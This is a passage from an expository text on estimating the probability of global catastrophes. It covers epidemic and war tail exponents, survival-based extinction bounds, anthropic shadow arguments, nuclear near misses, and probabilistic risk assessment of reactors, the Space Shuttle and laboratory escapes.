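Decision-makers need a probability per year, which depends on how often epidemics occur as well as how large they are. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated both from 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They measured each epidemic by its intensity, which is deaths divided by world population and by duration in years. Intensity has no natural upper limit, so they did not need the conversion that Cirillo and Taleb used.

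Marani and colleagues assumed that the distribution of epidemic intensities has stayed the same, and estimated its tail exponent as 0.71. They let the number of epidemics per year vary. If P(i) is the probability that a single epidemic stays below intensity i, then the probability that all n epidemics in a year do so is P(i)ⁿ. They averaged this probability over the yearly counts in each 20-year period.

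The 1918–1920 influenza killed about 5.7 people per thousand per year. If epidemics occur as often as they did from 2000 to 2019, the yearly chance of one at least that intense is 1 in 400. Such an epidemic would kill at least 47 million people a year at today's population. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly chance runs from 1 in 332 to 1 in 489, but it does not account for the possibility that the model behind the estimate is wrong.

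All the main estimates of the tail exponent are below 1, even though the studies measured different things.

| Records | Measure of size | Exponent as published | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 interstate wars, 1823–2003 | Battle deaths | 1.53 (density) | 0.53 |
| 565 conflicts, AD 1–2015 | All deaths | ξ = 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 72 epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | All deaths | ξ = 1.62 | 0.62 |
| 395 epidemics, 1600–1945 | Deaths per head per year | ξ = 1.40 | 0.71 |

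The two epidemic studies can rank the same event very differently. One of the largest epidemics Cirillo and Taleb list is a plague pandemic that killed 18.5 million people between 1855 and 1960, but its intensity was low because the deaths were spread over a century. Cirillo and Taleb also pooled nearly 25 centuries of epidemics without estimating a current rate, whereas Marani and colleagues used only a period with better records and allowed the rate to change over time.

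Their results can still be compared at the threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, or 830 million people. The figures below apply the published curves to that threshold, except for the first row, which counts past events. By Cirillo and Taleb's central estimates, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death each killed more than a quarter of the people then alive.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly chance that an epidemic kills a tenth of humanity |
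|---|---|
| Two such epidemics since 429 BC | 1 in 1,200 |
| Cirillo and Taleb's curve, rate of large epidemics since 429 BC | 1 in 7,800 |
| Cirillo and Taleb's curve, rate of large epidemics since 1600 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Marani and colleagues' curve, rate since 2000, all deaths within a year | 1 in 3,100 |

These estimates differ by at most a factor of seven, which is less than the uncertainty in any of them. A count of two events is compatible with anything from about 1 in 340 to 1 in 10,000. The last row extends the curve to an intensity more than 17 times that of the 1918 influenza. In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended the curve further and estimated the average wait for a pandemic that kills most of humanity at less than 12,000 years. The main text of the published article does not repeat that figure.

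### Old death tolls and missing events

Historians' estimates of death tolls from early wars and epidemics vary widely. Cirillo and Taleb list 25 to 100 million deaths for the Plague of Justinian, and even for the 1918 influenza the range is 17 to 100 million. The figure of 13 million for the An Lushan rebellion is based on a fall in the number of people on China's tax registers. Part of that fall may have occurred because the rebellion left fewer officials to count people, and the true toll could be a tenth of that figure.

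The tail exponent is fairly robust to such errors. Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of their epidemic data, altering each toll at random by up to 20%, and ξ stayed above 1 in every copy. In their war study, they drew each toll from the whole range between its lowest and highest estimates, and ξ again hardly changed. Marani and colleagues allowed errors of up to 50%. But these tests treat the errors as independent, so they would not reveal a shared bias, such as chroniclers exaggerating the tolls of most ancient disasters.

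Missing events are a greater problem for the rate than for the exponent. An analysis of the tail discards small epidemics anyway, so it loses little if historians never recorded them. Missing large ones make catastrophes look rarer. Of the 25 epidemics above Cirillo and Taleb's threshold, 15 began after 1600, in about a sixth of the period. Perhaps large epidemics became more common as populations grew and travelled, or perhaps many earlier ones left no record. The yearly chance of a global catastrophe changes more than threefold depending on which period supplies the rate. (Disasters that would have left no observers are missing for a different reason.)

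The definition of an event affects the result. Historians group more than a century of campaigns into the "Mongol invasions", which turns many smaller conflicts into one enormous one. Cirillo and Taleb considered splitting any conflict longer than 25 years, but noted that this cutoff would be arbitrary. Death tolls for ongoing events are also incomplete. Cirillo and Taleb's epidemic data, from April 2020, list 133,500 deaths from COVID-19, too few for it to enter the tail analysis. About a year later, Marani and colleagues counted more than 3.5 million.

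### When conditions change

The world has changed since these events took place, a problem that better records would not solve. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, criticizes analysts who took the near absence of catastrophic natural pandemics as proof that they are rare. He argues that this reasoning neglects selection biases in the historical record and the reasons the risk changes over time. He concludes that the probability is more uncertain than those analysts supposed, so the risk could be lower or higher than they thought.

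Marani and colleagues estimate that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was 1 in 91 at the time and is 1 in 400 now. The difference comes entirely from the number of epidemics per year, which varied ninefold over the record. They warn that environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, which would raise the chance to 1 in 127.

Marani and colleagues left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, and therefore excluded everything after 1945. Their curve describes epidemics that medicine does little to stop, so it probably overstates the danger from a treatable disease. They put the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 at 1 in 59. In some models, COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries without public health restrictions. Marani and colleagues put the yearly chance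 of an epidemic of that greater intensity at 1 in 209.

Other changes have increased the danger. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could not have affected people in Australia, whereas a regional war today could in principle draw in the whole world. Nearly all of the historical record predates nuclear weapons and air travel. Analysts can let the rate of events vary over time, as Marani and colleagues did, but they have much less evidence on whether the tail has changed, because the events that would show this are so rare.

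### Extrapolating to biological attacks

The historical record is thinnest for deliberate attacks with biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extended power laws to such attacks anyway, in a calculation that they label "naive". (They estimated the risk from laboratory research separately.) For terrorism with biological or chemical weapons they took a tail exponent of 0.5 from earlier research. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then

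(5 billion)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014.

They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that a disaster of that size would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of about 1.4 in a million.

One estimate for war uses a tail exponent of 0.41, which implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. It assumes that a new war starts every two years, that there is a 10% chance biological weapons caused the deaths in a war that large, and that there is then a 10% chance of extinction. Under these assumptions, the yearly risk of extinction from biological warfare is about 1 in 2 million.

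Both calculations start the power law at a single death. Clauset found that the power law for interstate wars holds only above 7,061 battle deaths, and his curve would make wars with five billion deaths about four times as common as the war calculation does. For terrorism, starting at one death probably makes the estimate too high, because the formula treats every attack as fatal. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anybody, with five deaths. If only one attack in 42 is fatal, the same formula gives a risk about 40 times lower. The formula also extends the curve to a death toll a billion times larger than that of the anthrax letters.

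Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their figures conservative because past attacks cannot reflect the chance that technology will make advanced biological weapons cheap and easy to produce. They also expect better vaccines and surveillance to reduce the danger, and say that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Their calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones on a larger scale, and the main worry about engineered diseases is that this assumption will fail.

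Some hazards have no record of even small events from which to extrapolate. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that researchers assessing entirely unprecedented developments must often rely primarily on experts' subjective judgement.

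## What survival and near misses can tell us

There are no past human extinctions to fit a curve to, but there is a record of human survival. It spans about 200,000 years, which is about 2,500 times as long as the 80 years without a nuclear war.

### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that record to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has thought of. The reasoning resembles the rule of three. If these causes have the same small chance p of ending the species every year, the chance of surviving n years, (1 − p)ⁿ, is very close to e^(−np). Fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so with n rounded to 200,000,

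P(survival) ≈ e^(−200,000p).

An annual risk of 1 in 1,000 would make survival to the present a fluke of about 1 in 10^87. To get a limit, the analyst picks the least likely history they are willing to accept, with probability c, and solves for p:

p = −ln(c)/200,000.

If c is one in ten, −ln(c) is 2.3 and p is about 1 in 87,000. If c is one in a million, −ln(c) is 13.8 and p is about 1 in 14,000. The rule of three, which sets c at one in twenty, would give 1 in 67,000. Counting from an earlier date lowers these limits.

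| Start of the record | Years survived | Limit if c is one in ten | Limit if c is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

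Even the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year is only about 0.1% per century. Other evidence agrees with the limits. Fossil-based estimates for mammals go no higher than about 1 extinction per 560,000 years for each species, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, five times as often as the 1 in 87,000 limit, but such eruptions need not threaten extinction. The largest of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

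If the risk varied over time, the limit applies to its average. Applying the limit today also requires assuming that the risk is no higher now than it was for our ancestors. That is reasonable for asteroids and volcanoes, but not for nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which our ancestors did not face. Natural epidemics fall in between, because modern travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that the limits still constrain estimates of that risk. Anyone who puts the annual chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk at least 14 times.

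The limits also apply only to extinction. A global catastrophe such as the Black Death did not interrupt the record of survival at all.

### The anthropic shadow

An obvious objection to this use of history is that observers might find a clean record however dangerous the world was, because some histories would have left nobody to observe them. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

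Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) give a simple model of this idea in *Anthropic Shadow*. In their example, a Toba-scale eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 2,000 such planets, 1,000 have no eruption. The other 1,000 have one, and observers survive on 100 of them. That leaves 1,100 planets with observers, of which 100, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

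In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving observers who find a disaster in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

This share falls to zero as Q does, whatever the value of P. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. More data of the same kind cannot help, because every observer's history will be free of such events, even if they are common. The argument applies most strongly to hazards that scientists know mainly from traces on Earth, such as supervolcanoes. Estimates of the danger from exploding stars are less affected, because astronomers can count explosions in other galaxies.

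### A bound from the age of the Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that a catastrophe on Earth would not have erased. Other planets can provide this evidence for many planet-destroying events. For example, none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole. Other planets can't provide it for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Vacuum decay would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming before it arrived.

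For vacuum decay, they used the Earth's formation date. Suppose the decay occurs at a constant rate, with an average wait of τ. A region of space then survives until time t after the Big Bang with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, most regions are destroyed before their later planets can form, so nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

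To turn this into a bound, Tegmark and Bostrom took a simulated curve of how many habitable planets formed at each time, multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), and rescaled it to a total probability of 1. They then measured how much of the curve lay at 9.1 billion years or later. The result doesn't depend on how long observers take to evolve, which is unknown, because the delay contributes the same factor to every planet. With τ below 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. With τ below 1.1 billion years, fewer than 0.1% would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the rate at no more than about one sterilizing event per billion years. They also used this figure to put an upper bound on the risk from particle colliders.

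In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected that the factor e^(−t/τ) makes sense only if a catastrophe can prevent a planet from forming as well as destroy it afterwards. An asteroid, for example, cannot hit a planet that does not exist yet. If the danger begins only when the planet forms, early and late planets have the same chance of surviving long enough to produce observers, and we cannot infer the rate from the Earth's formation date. Kent is right about asteroids, but his objection does not apply to vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not it contained planets. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay.

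### Is survival evidence of safety?

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is needed. Survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that the rate is low. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel.

This is easiest to see with two kinds of planets, dangerous ones with a 50% chance of an eruption and calm ones with a 10% chance. As before, observers survive one eruption in ten.

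| | Dangerous planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| No eruption | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Eruption, observers survive | 100 | 20 |
| Eruption, observers die | 900 | 180 |

Suppose someone who does not know which kind of planet they live on finds no eruption in its past. Of the 2,800 planets with that history, 1,000 are dangerous, so the chance that theirs is dangerous is 36%. If they find an eruption, the odds that it is dangerous are 100 to 20, or five to one. A Martian who studied the same planet from a safe distance would reach the same figures. Thomas uses a similar pair, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, and asks why they should disagree about the volcanoes when they have the same geological evidence. Thomas holds that the evidence they actually have carries the same weight for both, even though only Jill could have found a fatal eruption.

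The algebra is short. The chance of getting through n periods with k eruptions, all of them survived, is

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k.

The last factor, Q^k, does not contain P, so it does not affect comparisons between values of P. The value of P that best fits the evidence is k/n, the observed frequency. The general formula in *Anthropic Shadow* has the same form, which rather weakens the case for the factor of 5.5 given a page earlier.

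The dispute depends on whether one's own survival counts as evidence. A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that it does not, because people could never have observed anything else. On this view, one should compare only the planets that still have observers. Among them, no eruption is on record for 1,000 of the 1,100 dangerous planets (91%) and 1,800 of the 1,820 calm ones (99%). Finding no eruption therefore lowers the chance that the planet is dangerous only from 50% to 48%.

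The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* tests this with Russian roulette. A player picks at random between two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and has to play again. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Somebody who learned nothing from surviving the first round would still be happy to switch. This seems a decisive reason to treat survival as evidence, at least when the aim is to choose well.

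The post also describes what the anthropic shadow argument would need in order to work. Inhabited planets would have to be so numerous that some observers would exist at any rate of disaster. People would also have to regard themselves as random picks from a narrow group, or reference class, containing only observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Nobody has a clear reason to draw the reference class so narrowly. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough, which would seem to count against a result that needs a small one. But theorists still disagree about the basic rules. Some rules favour theories on which more observers exist, and others favour theories on which fewer do. Thomas accepts that the full answer depends on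 such contested choices.

The choice makes little difference to the bounds on natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how the bounds would change if humans had to pass some further step, such as inventing writing or science, before they could study their own past. When that step could occur by chance at any time, the bounds rose by less than a factor of two, however slow the step was on average. If extinction were common, the few species that reached science would have done so unusually fast and would have a short history, unlike humanity.

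The exception is a step that always takes about 200,000 years and can never come early. The record would then be worthless as evidence, because any species able to read it would have survived at least that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible, because the pace of development has varied a great deal. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but spread widely in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

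Thomas would drop even this correction, because humanity's survival for long enough to develop science is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The same reasoning gives an average wait of at least 4.5 billion years for vacuum decay at 95% confidence, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion.

### Learning from disasters that nearly happened

The anthropic shadow matters even less for most disasters that people have caused or might cause, because these would leave survivors. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* ignores survivorship bias in its war records on the grounds that no conflict before 1960 had more than a negligible chance of affecting all of humanity. Researchers can learn more from the short nuclear record by studying events that almost became disasters.

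In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, the risk researcher Gordon Woo (2017) treats history as only one of the ways events could have gone. The analyst takes a real event, changes conditions that could easily have been different, and estimates the probability and loss for each altered version. Woo's *Downward Counterfactuals* (2025) takes its title from a psychological term for thoughts about how the past could have turned out worse. In *What if?*, the insurance market Lloyd's gives the example of an airliner at San Francisco that nearly caused the worst disaster in aviation history before the pilot pulled up at the last second. A list of crashes would omit this event. Lloyd's also asks what would have happened if West Africa had been in a civil war during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The actual death toll reflects a region mostly at peace, and a curve fitted to actual tolls does not account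 for that luck.

Near misses can also update a rate. If k near misses occurred in T years, and the i-th had a probability qᵢ of becoming a disaster, a simple estimate of the yearly rate of disasters from this source is

(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_k) / T.

This works well when the q's are known. Beard and colleagues mention a hypothetical class of asteroid that strikes the Earth with probability 0.004 a year. A century of records would have a 67% chance of containing no strikes, and a count of strikes alone would then provide little information about the rate. But the q's can be calculated from geometry. A circle ten times as wide as the Earth has 100 times the area, so about 40 such asteroids should pass through it in a century. Observers could count those and divide by 100 to estimate the expected number of strikes, with a standard error of only about 16%. (The Earth's gravity pulls in some asteroids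 that would otherwise miss, so the real divisor is somewhat smaller.)

### Two nuclear close calls

No such geometry exists for nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, but then talked with other officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, and decided to surface.

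On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

Both events fit a pessimistic reading as well as an optimistic one, because each shows one safeguard failing and another holding. A pessimist will conclude that avoiding war depended on the temperament of whoever happened to be on duty. The optimistic reading is that the safeguards worked. The submarine's officers conferred before acting, and the Soviet warning system had a human check because machines make mistakes. Even if Petrov had passed on the warning, his superiors would still have had to believe it and order a launch.

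The yearly chance of war by this route is the number of close calls per year multiplied by the chance that a close call becomes a war. Each new close call without a war raises the estimate of the first number and lowers the estimate of the second, so counting more close calls does not settle how likely war is. Suppose there have been k close calls in 80 years and none led to war. With the same even prior that gave a chance of 1 in 82 after 80 quiet years, the estimated chance that the next close call leads to war is 1/(k + 2).

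| Close calls in 80 years | Close calls per year | Chance that the next becomes a war | Yearly chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 1 in 4 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1 in 12 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 0.375 | 1 in 32 | 1.2% |

Increasing the number of close calls fifteenfold less than doubles the estimate. To learn more, the analyst needs an independent estimate of how close each one came to war. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If those odds are taken literally and averaged over 80 years, that crisis alone accounts for a risk of 0.4% to 0.6% a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that even if only one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, Kennedy's odds would put the extinction risk for 1962 at more than four times their limit of 1 in 14,000 for natural causes.

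But Kennedy's odds were a personal impression, formed without knowing about the torpedo, and nobody can rerun the crisis to check them. People also respond to close calls. In 1963, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link so that their leaders would not have to rely on slow messages in another crisis. The odds in 1962 therefore describe a system that has since changed. To estimate today's danger, analysts have to work out which steps still lie between an alarm and a launch, and how likely each safeguard is to fail.

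## Building a probability from chains of failures

Probabilistic risk assessment, a standard engineering method, uses smaller, observed failures to estimate the chance of a disaster that nobody has seen. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), the method gained prominence during the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear and chemical industries also adopted it.

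### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with one failure and branches forwards to its possible outcomes. In a nuclear reactor, the first failure might be a broken cooling pipe. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after the reactor shuts down, so the core will melt unless an emergency system pumps in water. If the core melts, the containment building may still keep most of the radioactivity inside.

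As an invented example, suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment leaks early in one melt out of ten. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the pipe break by the probabilities along each branch.

| What follows the broken pipe | Calculation | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | 0.001 × 0.99 | about 1 in 1,000 |
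| Core melts, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 1 in 110,000 |
| Core melts, containment leaks early | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 1 million |

Each number after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened.

A fault tree works backwards. It derives the probability of a system failure, such as the 1 in 100 for emergency cooling, from the probabilities of component failures. At an "and" gate all the components must fail, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. At an "or" gate any one failure is enough, so the analyst adds them. (Strictly, one should subtract the overlap, but it is tiny when the probabilities are small.)

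Suppose the cooling system has two pumps, either of which could do the job, and gets its power from the grid or from a diesel generator. Each pump fails one time in 20, as does the generator, and the grid is down after 15% of pipe breaks. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or both power sources fail:

(0.05 × 0.05) + (0.15 × 0.05) = 0.0025 + 0.0075 = 0.01.

Three-quarters of the risk comes from the power supply. A second generator would cut the total to about 0.003, and a third pump only to about 0.008. Moderate errors in the inputs wouldn't change which improvement helps more, so a fault tree can be a good guide to what to fix even when its total is unreliable.

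### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying component failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent. Take three safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, all three will fail together with probability

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a billion.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flood, that disables all three. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. This is 100,000 times the first answer, and the independent failures add almost nothing to it. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would lower the first answer to 1 in a trillion but leave the second at 1 in 10,000.

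In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. In 1975, for example, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to cable insulation. The fire knocked out several safety systems whose cables ran through the same area. The operators prevented a meltdown by improvising with other pumps.

Analysts can add a shared cause to a fault tree if they think of it. Beard and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks, which extend fault trees by giving each event a table of probabilities that depend on the events feeding into it. A flood can then raise the failure rate of every pump and generator at once. But when there is little evidence for filling in the tables, the result depends heavily on the modeller's prior beliefs.

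### Reactor predictions and the accident record

The first full-scale test of these methods on nuclear power was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The engineer Norman Rasmussen led 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. American reactors of the relevant type had then run for some 200 reactor-years without a core meltdown. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only a yearly chance above 1.5% per reactor. The study's estimate was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, 300 times lower, so most of the reassurance came from its fault and event trees rather than from the operating record.

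Its summary put an average person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles. The reactor figure covered only deaths soon after an accident, not later cancers. The summary also put the uncertainty in the accident probabilities at a factor of five either way.

Critics attacked the calculations, and the commission set up an outside review. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but the error margins "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The study made reactors look more dangerous by not accounting for operators improvising, as they had at Browns Ferry, but safer by handling common-cause failures poorly. The reviewers doubted that fires and earthquakes added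 as little risk as the study concluded, and noted that no tree can be complete. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established.

The commission accepted these findings, and its staff became wary of the method. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Thomas Wellock, recounts how the accident restored the method's reputation. The 1975 study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important routes to a melt, and both contributed to the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not adequately reflect this finding from the 1975 study.

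There is now enough experience to check the figure of 1 in 20,000. The counts below include only severe melts in commercial power reactors, and the reactor-years are approximate.

| | Reactor-years | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Actual melts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| World | 20,000 | 1 | 5, in 3 accidents |

The American record is weak evidence against the prediction, because at the predicted rate there was a 22% chance of at least one melt. The world record of five melts looks worse for the prediction, though three of them happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, when one tsunami flooded the backup power of several reactors. If melts were independent, the chance of five or more would have been only 0.4%. Counting Fukushima as one accident leaves three accidents, and the chance of three or more was 8%. One of the three, Chernobyl, also involved a reactor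 design that the study did not cover.

The true rate may well have been several times higher than predicted, near the edge of the study's stated range. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews for the electricity industry, judged that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. The evidence fits that judgment less well, because at a true rate of 1 in 240,000 the United States would have had about a 2% chance of any melt.

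### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle is a better test because it flew often enough for us to estimate its failure rate. After *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the official inquiry and asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

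The Shuttle programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses was 39% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, but less than one in a million under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Two losses are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 550, so the record doesn't fix the rate precisely, but it does refute the managers' estimate.

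*Challenger* was also a case of common-cause failure. The joint that leaked had two rubber seals, the second a backup for the first, and the cold on launch morning stiffened both.

### One model of a laboratory escape, two answers

Reactors and Shuttles eventually supplied a record to check against. No such record exists for a pandemic caused by research on altered influenza viruses, so the estimates depend entirely on the inputs. Around 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier and others altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, in order to learn how a pandemic strain might arise. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby argued in 2014 that such work was too dangerous. Their model had two steps:

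chance of an escape = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection then spreads.

For the first step, they used a rate of 0.2% a year, based on American reports of four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years in high-containment laboratories. For the second, they used a probability of 5% to 60%. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of such experiments, gives their result as a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory-year of a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), combined the same two steps for the Rotterdam laboratory and expected an escape less than once in 33 billion years.

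Beard and colleagues note that the two answers differ by more than seven orders of magnitude. The ratio is about 40 million, and all of it comes from eight changes that Fouchier made to the inputs.

| Fouchier's change | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts 10 workers, not the average laboratory's 34 | 3.4 | American reports |
| Uses fewer than one viral infection, not four of any kind | 4 | American reports |
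| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated workers | 2.9 | 65% efficacy |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy |
| Treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Assumes one contact at most, not about 100 |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | Assumption, citing ferret tests |

The first five factors make infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make spread 20,000 times less likely. Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, together reduce the probability by a factor of 100,000.

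Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to nearly every line of Fouchier's calculation. They called the factor of 10 arbitrary and thought vaccines and drugs would cut the spread of virus by a factor of 5 to 8 at best, not 100. The infection rate already included many workers with vaccines and drugs, so Fouchier was counting that protection twice. They also applied the rule of three to the absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives an upper limit of 3/2,044, or 0.15% a year, barely lower than their original 0.2%.

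They preferred to measure exposure by hours worked, because many people with access to a laboratory spend little time there. One group of US government laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of high-containment work. That is about 1% per full-time year, roughly 700 times the per-person rate Fouchier started with.

The most serious problem is that a common cause can make several safeguards fail together. Antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the two measures together cannot reduce the chance of spread by more than a factor of ten, however well they work in the other nine cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent out dangerous material they believed was harmless. Precautions at the original laboratory would not have protected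 the people who received it.

Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to an unusually careful one, and that ferret viruses may spread badly among people. But the chance that one of the assumptions is badly wrong is far greater than one in 33 billion, so the figure should not reassure anyone. (The same holds for any tiny probability that rests on a fallible argument.)

Later estimates are closer to those of Lipsitch and Inglesby. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulates a community of 1,000 people in which one laboratory worker catches a virus like the original strain of COVID-19. Without routine testing, the infection led to an outbreak of at least 50 cases 42% of the time. Testing workers five times a week lowered this to 12% on optimistic assumptions. The result shows how hard it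 is to stop an infection that spreads before symptoms appear, but it does not refute Fouchier directly, because the virus is not ferret-adapted influenza and the simulated workers had no vaccine.

Cohen and colleagues also cite Lynn Klotz's estimate that 14 laboratories working on such influenza viruses pose a 2.5% risk of a pandemic over five years. This is about 0.04% per laboratory-year, within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

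In a detailed assessment, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that accidents in all such American research have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the work takes place in the United States. This gave a worldwide estimate of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. The fiftyfold range comes from Gryphon's estimate, and the two multipliers are additional guesses.

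### Longer chains, for nuclear war and AI

In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman used a chain of four steps to estimate the annual risk that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in nuclear war. He put the rate of events that could start such a crisis at 6% a year, the chance that one would grow into a full crisis at a third, the chance that somebody would then use a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and the chance that this would lead to full-scale war at 10% to 50%. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 0.02% and 0.5% a year.

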